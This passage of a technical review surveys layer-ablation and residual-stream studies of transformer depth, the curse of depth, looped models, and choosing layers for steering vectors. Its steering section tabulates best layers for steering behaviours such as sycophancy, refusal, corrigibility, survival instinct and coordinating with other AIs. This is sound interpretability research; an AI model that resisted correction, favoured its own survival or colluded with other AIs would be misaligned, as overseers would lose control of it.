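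Song and colleagues call the critical heads reasoning heads, but they tested them only on GSM8K. Without a comparison on another kind of writing, the heads could just as well be ones the model needs to produce any usable text. Layer 35 is also the model's last layer, and Gromov and colleagues found the last layer indispensable in most models whatever the task.

The paper's claims about depth don't quite agree either. Its abstract states that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers, and its first GSM8K experiment, which includes Llama-3.1-8B, finds middle and deep layers most sensitive. A later GSM8K experiment uses the same model and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the stronger model's written solutions. This experiment finds shallow and middle layers most sensitive, with losses of 0.6 or more, and the paper describes the deeper layers as only stabilising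 the result.

Song and colleagues also replaced the distilled model's attention output matrices, through which each attention sublayer writes to the stream, with the original model's. Replacing a single matrix in an early or middle layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.06, while replacing one in a late layer had less effect. When the replacements accumulated, accuracy fell by up to 0.4 after the first few layers. However, this tests where distillation changed something that the rest of the model relies on, which may not be where the model reasons.

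Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed each layer in turn from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both models need their first layers to write coherently at all. Beyond those, maths accuracy depended mainly on layers 15 and 18 in Llama (relative depths of 0.5–0.6, numbering layers from zero) and on layer 23 in Qwen (about 0.86). The claim that reasoning needs deep layers therefore fits Qwen but describes Llama poorly.

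Removing these layers lowered maths accuracy by 60–80%, whereas on TriviaQA no layer stood out and the largest drops were 10–30%. The same layers were critical in the original models and in versions trained with instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. This fits poorly with the claim by Song and colleagues that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly over the layers, although their distilled Llama was only slightly more robust in its deeper layers.

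When Qwen was asked, with layer 23 removed, how long someone needs to read 120 pages at 0.4 pages per minute, it wrote fluently and correctly set up the division 120/0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested whether such failures come from having to write a long answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 200 sums such as "(7 + 5) - 6" and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle still lowered accuracy substantially, so the model had lost some of its ability to calculate. On a summarisation task, most removals did little harm. Removing layers also commonly caused repetitive or rambling text, but this didn't closely track the maths losses. Without layer 24, for example, Mistral rambled on after giving a valid answer, but its scores held up.

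A small loss of reliability does more damage in long answers. If removing a layer raises the chance of an error from 1% to 5% per step, and errors are independent and never corrected, accuracy on a one-step question falls from 99% to 95%, while accuracy on a twenty-step problem falls from 82% to 36%. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that as layers were removed from Qwen3-8B, MMLU accuracy declined gradually, but accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems collapsed after one layer and was near zero once 10% were gone. Compounding errors may partly explain this difference. They can't fully explain the GSM8K profiles, however, because compounding should magnify the damage from removing any layer, and the large losses occur at only a few.

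Fine-tuning doesn't fully repair this kind of damage, even when it targets the right task. When Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Full fine-tuning on the intact model's own solutions to GSM8K training problems raised it to only 51.5%. The stability that Gromov and colleagues saw on MMLU is therefore a poor guide to whether a pruned model can still do maths.

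### Layer profiles of two small models

Small models allow more exhaustive tests. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, profiled all 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The intact model scored 22.6. Wietrzykowski calls the test ablation, but it replaced each layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights, so the model still had a working layer there, only the wrong one. A second test added random noise to the weights of 13 layers. Some of the results, with the first column worked out from the reported percentages, were:

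| Layer (from 0) | Perplexity with neighbours' average | Perplexity with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6 | 38.6 |
| 1 | 641 | 54.7 |
| 8 | 564 | 58.4 |
| 10 | 2,253 | 58.7 |
| 11 | 14,355 | 4,323 |
| 17 | 22.5 | 18.5 |
| 24 | 48.6 | 26.8 |
| 29 | 22.6 | 1,289 |

Layer 11, a little more than a third of the way up, stands out in both tests. Layer 10 matters enormously in one test and moderately in the other, and the results for layer 29 conflict completely. Layers 0 and 29 each have only one neighbour, so the averaging formula doesn't apply to them. Their scores probably stayed unchanged because nothing was replaced, but Wietrzykowski classes both layers as redundant.

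The paper also calls layers 14 and 17 "anti-layers", because the model predicted better with noise in them. But the profile comes from ten sentences, too little text to establish that a trained layer makes predictions worse.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed larger parts from Falcon-H1-0.5B. Each of its 36 layers contains an ordinary attention path and, alongside it, a Mamba-2 path, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at individual tokens. They switched off one kind of path in the early, middle or late third of the layers and left everything else in place:

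| Removed | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.8% | 40% | 51.2% |
| Mamba-2, early third | 25.5% | 2% | 27.4% |
| Mamba-2, middle third | 45.4% | 28% | 45.7% |
| Mamba-2, late third | 53.8% | 16% | 48.5% |
| Attention, early third | 27.8% | 4% | 44.2% |
| Attention, middle third | 44.1% | 0% | 41.2% |
| Attention, late third | 55.3% | 26% | 49.2% |

Removing either the attention or the Mamba-2 paths from the last third of the layers lowers MMLU by three points or less, but it lowers GSM8K by 24 points in one case and 14 in the other. Removing either from the early layers brings MMLU close to chance, though HellaSwag drops less without the early attention paths than without the early Mamba-2 paths.

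The GSM8K figures for the thirds come from only 50 problems, so the gap between 28% and 16% is only six problems. The drop to zero without middle attention is harder to explain by chance. It is consistent with what Nepal and colleagues found about mid-depth layers in Llama, though a half-billion-parameter hybrid is weak evidence about larger, ordinary transformers.

### From damage to function

Removing one of the first layers changes the input to every later layer. These profiles are therefore an unsafe guide to what the first layers do, even though they seem to place retrieval there and arithmetic in the middle or further up. The effect on later layers was clear when Borobia and colleagues removed six random layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, another small hybrid model, which has 24. They ran five trials. Perplexity averaged 350 in the four that kept layer 0 and reached 204,370 in the one that removed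 it.

Early damage can spread through the attention that many heads place on the first token of a text, often a start-of-text marker. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that deleting only what the first layer's MLP writes at that marker in Llama 3 8B stopped the marker from attracting this attention at any depth. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the effect to one early layer, where the first token's vector suddenly becomes very large. Removing such a layer changes how heads attend throughout the rest of the model, whatever the task.

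The key-value results from the first few layers are weak evidence that retrieval happens there, because a model with a broken input would fail at nearly any task. The drops at layers 8 and 10 of LLaMA-1 7B are better evidence, because removing the intervening layers hardly affects performance on the task.

Skipping a component also removes any constant it supplies. If a head adds the same vector for every input, later layers may fail without it even though its output doesn't depend on the text. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) checked for this by mean ablation of the first-layer heads (replacing their outputs with their averages over inputs) in a small transformer that continues number sequences. The mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so their contribution hardly depended on the input. Whole-layer studies usually skip the layer outright,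 so their results combine the effect of losing the constant with the effect of losing the input-dependent output.

A small loss is also inconclusive, because later layers may compensate for the removed one, as McGrath and colleagues observed. Removing several layers together could reveal this compensation, but the result depends on which layers are removed. Wietrzykowski set the weights of nine supposedly redundant layers of SmolLM2 to zero, and perplexity rose to 15.5 million. The nine apparently included layers 0 and 29, which the averaging test had not measured, so the result doesn't show that the other seven compensate for one another.

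Accuracy can also hide differences once it falls to the level of guessing. Borobia and colleagues removed either the six attention layers or six random layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was about 21% either way, but perplexity was 625 with the attention layers removed and averaged 41,154 with random layers removed.

Removing a layer gives the best evidence of what it does when the damage is selective. The closest example is layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B. Without it, the model still writes fluently, plans a solution correctly and loses comparatively little performance on trivia, but it gets the calculation wrong. The layer might do the calculation, or it might only pass on numbers that a later layer combines. Removing its attention and MLP sublayers separately helps only a little to settle this, because Nepal and colleagues found that both contribute. In layer 18 of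 Llama-3.1-8B, almost all of the loss comes from the MLP, so that sublayer is a better place to look for the calculation. Copying in that MLP's output from a run with different numbers, as Busigin and Pinter did with split words, would test whether the answer changes to match.

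## Whether the second half computes or only refines

Deep layers could be necessary for written arithmetic either because they build intermediate results that later steps use, or only because they settle the next token from results already in the stream. Csordás and colleagues argue that current models use the second half of their layers mostly to settle the next token. They mainly study Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and take most of their measurements on ten random GSM8K problems.

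### The change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

The argument starts with how much each layer adds. With $\Delta_l = a_l + m_l$ for the contribution of layer $l$, its relative size is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert h_{l-1} \rVert}$$

A contribution of length 5 has a ratio of 0.5 if the stream has length 10, but only 0.05 if the stream has grown to 100. In Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio is fairly steady through the first half and drops sharply near the middle, especially for the attention sublayers. It rises again only in the last few layers.

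The direction of the contribution changes at the same place. Csordás and colleagues measure it by cosine similarity with the stream:

$$\cos(\Delta_l, h_{l-1}) = \frac{\Delta_l \cdot h_{l-1}}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert\,\lVert h_{l-1} \rVert}$$

A positive value means the layer strengthens what the stream already contains, a negative value means it erases some of that content, and a value near zero means it writes something new. The value is briefly positive in the early layers, then negative for most of the first half. Near the middle it abruptly turns positive, and it stays positive in the later layers. A layer that erases one feature and writes another shows up only as erasing, so the measure misses the new feature.

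Neither number measures whether other layers use what a layer writes. To test this, Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer $s$ and computed $D(s,l)$, the relative change in the contribution of a later layer $l$, taking the maximum over all tokens and prompts. Zhang and colleagues also used this relative change. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less.

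A stricter version looks only at future tokens. It picks a position $t_s$ in the text, skips layer $s$ at that position and all earlier ones, and measures the effect on the positions after it:

$$D_{\text{future}}(s,l) = \max_{t > t_s} \frac{\lVert \Delta_l[t] - \bar\Delta_l[t] \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l[t] \rVert}$$

Here $\bar\Delta_l[t]$ is the contribution at position $t$ after the skip. Later positions can access earlier ones only through attention, so this shows whether the model reuses layer $s$'s output at later positions. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer has almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Some decline is unavoidable because deeper layers have fewer layers above them that could use their output, but that alone would produce a gradual decline rather than a sudden one at mid-depth.

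The last piece of evidence comes from the logit lens. Csordás and colleagues compared its distribution at each layer with the model's final one, using the KL divergence (0 for identical distributions) and the overlap between the top five tokens. The divergence starts to fall and the overlap starts to rise at about the depth where the other measures change. They conclude that from there on, the model makes incremental adjustments to a prediction, and that the information needed for this prediction is already in the residual stream.

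The second half is still needed. When Csordás and colleagues measured the change in output probabilities at all positions, including the current one, skipping a late layer mattered about as much as skipping an early one. Each late layer's work is important for the current token but largely independent of what neighbouring layers do. The future-token test also uses a fixed text, whereas in real generation a late layer that changes the next token changes the text the model reads from then on. This could reconcile these results with the damage that removing deep layers does to written solutions.

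The smaller and larger Llama models show the same pattern, and the conference version of the paper extends the analysis to the OLMo 2 family. Qwen 3 32B is a partial exception. Its early layers seem to work independently of one another, and information starts to move between tokens only at around layer 40, much of it through a single layer. Its late layers still have little effect on future predictions, but its first half is unlikely to do all the composing.

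### Whether harder problems use more layers

A layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A model that solves a problem in steps within one pass should therefore carry out later steps in deeper layers, and problems with more steps should need more layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues summarised each model's use of depth in a single number, the depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{l} l\, e_l}{\sum_{l} e_l}$$

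The weight $e_l$ is the importance of layer $l$, measured, for example, by its mean effect on later layers at future tokens. In a three-layer model with importances 3, 2 and 1, the score is 10/6, or about 1.7. Reversing the importances raises it to about 2.3.

They computed the score for MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and for MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of factual hops. With 20 examples for each level or number of hops, the score didn't rise with difficulty. In individual problems, they also replaced one token's stream with an average, uninformative one at each depth in turn, to see how far into its layers the model needed that token. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the tokens until about the middle layer and hardly any after that. It didn't need the numbers for later steps any longer than those for earlier steps.

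Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated these measurements on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined "effective depth" in three ways: the layer where the cosine similarity turns from negative to positive, the layer where the KL divergence falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the top-five overlap first exceeds 0.3. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned models gave these relative depths:

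| Model | Layers | Cosine changes sign | KL divergence halves | Overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Each column is fairly stable across sizes, which supports the claim that bigger models use their depth in the same proportions. But the columns differ by up to a quarter of the model's depth, which matters if the change is used as a split point. Part of the gap comes from the thresholds, since a divergence starts falling well before it has halved. The measures can also be erratic. For a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the KL rule gives layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on AIME problems and layer 1 on GSM8K.

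Hu and colleagues found no consistent increase in effective depth from HellaSwag to GSM8K to AIME, nor in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. They suggest that such models reason better by writing more steps rather than computing more per token. But the three datasets differ in more than difficulty. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) shows that if damage to early and late layers affects some types of token more than others, two corpora with different mixes of tokens will give different depth profiles even when the model treats each type the same way in both. The token mix could also hide a real difference in effective depth between the three datasets.

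The original tests have a related weakness. Many tokens in a worked solution to a hard problem are easy to predict, and the hard steps may be spread over several sentences, so the model may never need a long computation at any one token. Taking the maximum over tokens doesn't fix this, because a single demanding token can give an easy problem as high a score as a hard one.

For the claim about future tokens, however, using the maximum is cautious, since a small maximum implies a small average. The small sample is more of a problem for this claim. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because the model might use some late layers only rarely, but if it uses them for only one prompt in a hundred, ten random prompts will include no such prompt about 90% of the time.

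In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) designed a task without most of these problems. Each story states a chain of two to ten family relations and ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", so the model has to work out the answer at a single token. They wrote 100 stories for each chain length and read the answers with the logit lens. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also did poorly on the task.

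In a second experiment, Curth and colleagues used activation patching to trace how information moved through the model. They changed one relation in a story, then tried to restore the original prediction by patching one position at one layer. In longer stories, patching the changed word stopped working at an earlier layer, so the information had already moved to other positions. Models seem to start combining relations sooner when there are more of them. This is adaptive use of depth, but much of the adaptation is in when the process starts, and a depth score centred on late layers would not count an earlier start as more depth. The sample is small, with at most 30 stories per configuration, and Curth and colleagues call the findings for pretrained models "limited evidence".

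Training on the task made the effect clearer. After all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models were fine-tuned on these stories, the answers to longer chains emerged in later layers. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training, perhaps because they had no unused layers left for the extra steps. Models trained with restricted changes to the attention weights kept their language ability and handled longer chains. They also used more layers to combine information in longer stories, but the answers emerged in the lens at much the same depth for every length.

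Other work suggests that the second half sometimes does more than refine an answer the model has already reached. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, report that on multiple-choice questions, models identify the valid options in the first half and choose one of them in the second. Narrowing "one of A to D" to "B" refines the distribution, but choosing an option is also the whole task. The late layers can even lose a correct answer. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Curth and colleagues could read the correct relation at intermediate layers for up to 50% of the ten-hop stories, but the model's output was correct for only 10%, often because it output a blank instead.

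*Turbo Connection* (2026) cites a study by Biran and colleagues (2024) in which models resolve the first hop of a two-hop question in lower layers and the second in higher ones. This is composition across depth, which Csordás and colleagues did not find. Both results could be right if the second hop usually finishes before the middle of the network, or if composition happens on only some questions.

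### Layers that correspond by relative depth

If extra layers allowed new kinds of computation, a deep model should contain states with no counterpart in a shallow one. Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 28 layers, and Qwen2.5-14B, with 48. For every pair of layers, 1,344 in all, they trained a linear map $f_{l,m}$ to predict the larger model's stream at layer $l$ from the smaller model's stream at layer $m$, and measured the relative error:

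$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14B} - f_{l,m}(h_m^{1.5B}) \rVert}{\lVert h_l^{14B} \rVert}$$

The best matches lay along a diagonal. Layer 14 of the small model, for instance, should best match about layer 24 of the large one, since both are at half depth. Csordás and colleagues infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers in smaller steps.

The correspondence extends beyond this pair of models. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared layers by whether they place the same texts close together, which requires no trained map. Across many models, the most similar layers again had similar relative depths, not the same layer number. This is the best justification for reusing a relative depth from one backbone in another, at least as a starting point.

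It is weaker evidence that depth adds nothing new. A diagonal shows which layers match best, but even the best match can leave part of the larger model's state unexplained. That part might be small and still contain the results that only the larger model can compute.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers a reason why extra layers would help even if they did the same work. It finds that the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and attributes this to averaging. If layers make similar corrections with independent errors, doubling the number of layers halves the expected squared error. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open models and found that deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for width.

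### The curse of depth

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness of deep layers to the pre-norm design. Every sublayer receives an input of standard size and, at least before training, writes an output of about the same size, while the stream keeps growing. If each layer added an independent vector with variance 1, the stream would have a variance of about $l$ after $l$ layers, and a typical contribution would be $1/\sqrt{l}$ as long as the stream, which is 0.5 at layer 4 and 0.125 at layer 64.

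The same growth weakens a layer's response to its input. For a sublayer $f$ with input $x$, the derivative of the output is

$$\frac{\partial\,(x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))}{\partial x} = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)} \cdot \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)}{\partial x}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the input passing through unchanged. Normalisation divides the stream by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so the second term shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. When the second term is close to zero, the layer hardly transforms its input and contributes little to learning.

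How fast the variance grows is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract calls the growth exponential, but the proof only places it between linear and exponential, using the relation

$$\sigma_l^2 = \sigma_1^2\,\Theta\!\left(\prod_{k=1}^{l-1}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\right)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors". Read as an exact equation, this gives growth with roughly the square of depth, because each factor gets closer to 1 as $\sigma$ increases. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth under its own assumptions. Slower growth would still weaken deep layers, only more gradually. But any such smooth growth predicts a gradual decline, so it doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 70B changes abruptly near the middle or why the cosine similarity switches sign there.

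The best evidence for the role of normalisation comes from a controlled comparison by Sun and colleagues. They trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in whether normalisation came before each sublayer or after the sublayer's output was added to the residual stream. In the pre-norm model, removing most layers after the first made little difference to accuracy on easy science questions. In the post-norm model, removing early layers made little difference, but removing deep layers lowered accuracy.

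Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of each sublayer in layer $l$ by a fixed factor:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)$$

It adds no parameters. In the 130-million-parameter model, variance in the last layer reached about 175 without the scaling and about 25 with it. Perplexity fell at every size:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-norm | With LayerNorm Scaling |
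|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 2.2B | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250M | 3.9B | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350M | 6.0B | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1B | 8.9B | 17.02 | 15.71 |

The loss of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens improved from 2.69 to 2.50. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 43.0% to 44.9%. Removing deep layers from a model trained this way did more damage than before, which suggests the model relied on them more.

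Later tests have been less favourable. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.7B model on 400 billion tokens, far more than in the original experiments. LayerNorm Scaling no longer improved loss on held-out text (1.97, against 1.96 without it). It raised the score on a set of synthetic reasoning tasks from 35% to 44% but lowered it on maths word problems from 14% to 11%. The model also had a lower depth score than the baseline, and its predictions settled at earlier layers, the opposite of the method's intended effect. One possible reason is that dividing a deep sublayer's input by $\sqrt{l}$ also tends to shrink its output, so limiting the residual stream's growth doesn't guarantee larger relative contributions.

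In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256. But *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reproduced the problem that LayerNorm Scaling is meant to fix. As models got deeper, variance in the last layer rose and the layers became less effective.

Kapl and colleagues also showed that training a pre-norm model differently can make it use its late layers more. They started with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers during training, until it had all 24 layers. On a task that requires tracking the values of variables, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, but the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. One way of choosing which layers to copy raised accuracy on maths word problems from 14%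 to 19%, with the same loss on held-out text. So although pre-norm may make idle late layers likely, a model can have pre-norm and still use its late layers.

### Models that reuse their layers

Looped models run the same block of layers several times, so anything the block can compute is available at several depths. If late layers in ordinary models only repeated a generic refinement, replacing them with more passes through the same block should barely hurt performance. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that looping performs clearly worse than using distinct layers in small models. With the same number of parameters, looping gave about a third of the improvement that doubling the number of distinct layers gave. With the same amount of computation, the ordinary model's loss was about 0.10 lower than the looped model's, or about 10% lower perplexity. Distinct layers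 therefore learn something that repeating a block does not provide.

The advantage can reverse when training data are scarce. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a looped model scored 76.2% on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. An unlooped 48-layer model that used the same computation per token scored 70.8%. Among the unlooped models, those with more layers fitted the training data better but scored lower, which is typical of overfitting.

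On problems that require many steps, the training signal seems to matter as much as the number of layers. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained models to follow a chain of links through a permutation. At one learning rate, a looped model with an effective depth of 32 learned the task, but no ordinary model with 2 to 32 layers did. The ordinary 32-layer model learned it too once training also scored its predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24. It already had enough layers for the task, but the usual training, which scores only the final output, had not led it to use them. Csordás and colleagues had earlier found signs of the same effect. Small models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, whereas fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic changed little.

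Models that reuse layers still refine their predictions. Ouro, a language model that runs the same block of layers up to four times, has a learned signal for when to stop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that this signal favours stopping after the third pass for 34% of tokens and after the fourth for 49%. It also reports that predictions have mostly converged by the third pass, with some variation between tasks.

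*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that in the 2.6B version of Ouro, a looped model, each half of the repeated block goes through the same stages of inference as a whole Llama model. Ouro's developers made the 48-layer block by duplicating the layers of a 24-layer model, which duplicated the stages too. A relative depth of 0.75 therefore falls in the middle of the second sequence of stages in Ouro's block, but near the end of the only sequence in Llama. Huginn, another looped model, shows no recognisable stages.

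## At which depth steering vectors work best

A layer that suits steering in one model may be a poor choice in another, because the same relative depth can fall at different stages of the computation. Comparisons between layers must also measure how much steering damages the output, because strong enough steering changes the output of almost any model. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested models that generate both text and images, and found that the steered concept was most visible in text at a strength where fluency had already fallen by about a quarter.

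Steering effectiveness is therefore the change in behaviour at a stated cost in fluency and capability. Write $B(\alpha,l)$ for the behaviour score when steering at layer $l$ with strength $\alpha$, and $C(\alpha,l)$ for the change in accuracy on unrelated tests. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss, the effectiveness of layer $l$ is

$$E_\varepsilon(l) = \max_{\alpha:\ C(\alpha,l)\,\ge\,-\varepsilon}\ \big[B(\alpha,l) - B(0,l)\big]$$

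A layer sweep estimates this number at each candidate layer and keeps the layer with the highest value. The best layer can depend on how large a drop in MMLU score is allowed. Suppose steering at layer 12 makes flattering answers 30 points more common but lowers the MMLU score by 8 points, and weakening it until the drop is 2 points reduces the gain to 10. If steering at layer 15 gains at most 20 points and lowers the score by 1, layer 15 is better when the allowed drop is 2 points, and layer 12 is better when it is 10.

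Researchers account for the loss of text quality in different ways. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, adjust the steering strength until a judge model rates the text at 80 out of 100 for coherence, and compare methods at that level. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, count an output as a success only if it shows the target behaviour and remains readable. They search over the layer where they read the vector, the layer where they add it, and the strength. They also warn that the best score in such a search may overstate what a setting chosen in advance would achieve, since the best of many settings scores well partly by luck. The final score therefore needs to come from examples that were not used in the search.

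### Seven behaviours in four models

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, swept four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of seven behaviours and at every layer, Raj built a vector from 204 to 900 pairs of answers, using the many-pairs method of Panickssery and colleagues. The behaviour score is the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour when the model has only two answers to choose from. With $z^+$ and $z^-$ as the two answers' logits, it is the average over questions of

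$$\frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+} + e^{z^-}}$$

The sweep had two stages. Raj first steered at every layer with $\alpha$ at 1 and at −1 and found the layer where the two scores differed most. Around that layer, Raj then tried nine layers with nine strengths from −2 to 2, and kept the layer with the largest sum of two gains, the best increase in the behaviour and the best decrease. Counting layers from zero, the results were:

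| Behaviour | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Mistral 7B (32) | Qwen2.5 7B (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
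| Coordinating with other AIs | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |

The best layers for steering are at relative depths of about 0.35–0.52 in the three 32-layer models and 0.63–0.70 in Qwen2.5. Using the most common relative depth, 0.42, in Qwen2.5 would mean steering at layer 11, six layers before the earliest of its best layers. Within a model, the best layer differed by at most four layers between behaviours, so the choice of model affected the best layer more than the choice of behaviour did here.

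With the layer fixed, Raj looked for the strongest usable $\alpha$. A setting qualified if accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag stayed within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, judged by the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval on whichever test suffered most. Raj then froze each setting and tested it on new questions. Counting both directions of steering, there were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction:

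| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable setting | Held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

The behavioural effect was stable, with an average gain of 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on new questions. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Most failures under the tightest budget came from the capability tests, although Raj notes that statistical uncertainty could explain some of them.

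Raj chose the layer before looking at capability, so the table shows where behaviour moved most, which may not be where $E_\varepsilon(l)$ is highest. This method would have passed over a neighbouring layer with a slightly smaller effect and much less damage. The three protected tests also caught only some of the damage. At the 3-point settings, GSM8K accuracy fell by about 10 points on average, though with 64 problems per test, only 14 of the 56 drops were statistically clear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%.

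A model's choice between two answers is also an imperfect guide to what it writes. Raj had a judge model rate free-form answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. Sycophancy moved in the intended direction, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Steering refusal down lowered it from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering it up did not raise it (2.51). Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 when steered in either direction. The evidence for the layers in the table is therefore strongest for multiple-choice answers and, among free-form answers, for sycophancy.

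### Strength relative to the stream

The residual stream grows with depth, so a steering vector of fixed length is a weaker push in a deep layer than in a shallow one. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average stream length of 39.9 at layer 18 and 49.4 at layer 20 of the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B. A vector of length 10 is therefore about 25% as long as the stream at layer 18 and 20% as long at layer 20. If a sweep uses the same vector length at every layer, one layer may score better only because the push was stronger there.

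Raj's remedy is to report strength as a fraction of the stream. If $r_l$ is the average length of the unsteered stream at layer $l$, and $m_l$ the length to which Raj rescales all the behaviour vectors at that layer, the relative strength is

$$\eta = |\alpha|\,\frac{m_l}{r_l}$$

For example, when $m_l = 5$ and $r_l = 50$, an $\alpha$ of 2 gives a relative strength $\eta$ of 0.2. Keeping $\eta$ constant across layers makes the interventions comparable.

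Raj's layer selection, however, used the same range of $\alpha$ at every layer, so layers with a high ratio $m_l/r_l$ received a stronger push. A layer with a low ratio may have needed an $\alpha$ above 2 to reach its full effect. Only a separate experiment compared depths at equal relative strength. Raj steered one behaviour with $\eta = 0.2$ at seven relative depths from 0.25 to 0.75 and measured the effect on the other six behaviours. The average effect was 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths.

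This is evidence that models are more sensitive near that depth even when the steering is equally strong. But the figure averages all four models, so it does not show whether Qwen2.5 peaks later. It also measures side effects. The depth where a vector changes its target behaviour most may also be where it disturbs other behaviours most, which is another reason to include side effects in the sweep.

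### What curvature adds to a sweep

A study by Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, reports larger differences between behaviours. It uses three of the same models and starts from the problem that ordinary steering vectors push some inputs the wrong way. For a steering vector $v$, let $L(v)$ be the average of $-\log p(y)$, where $y$ is a token that would begin the desired kind of answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The second derivatives of $L$ form a matrix, the steering Hessian:

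$$H = \nabla_v^2 L(v)$$

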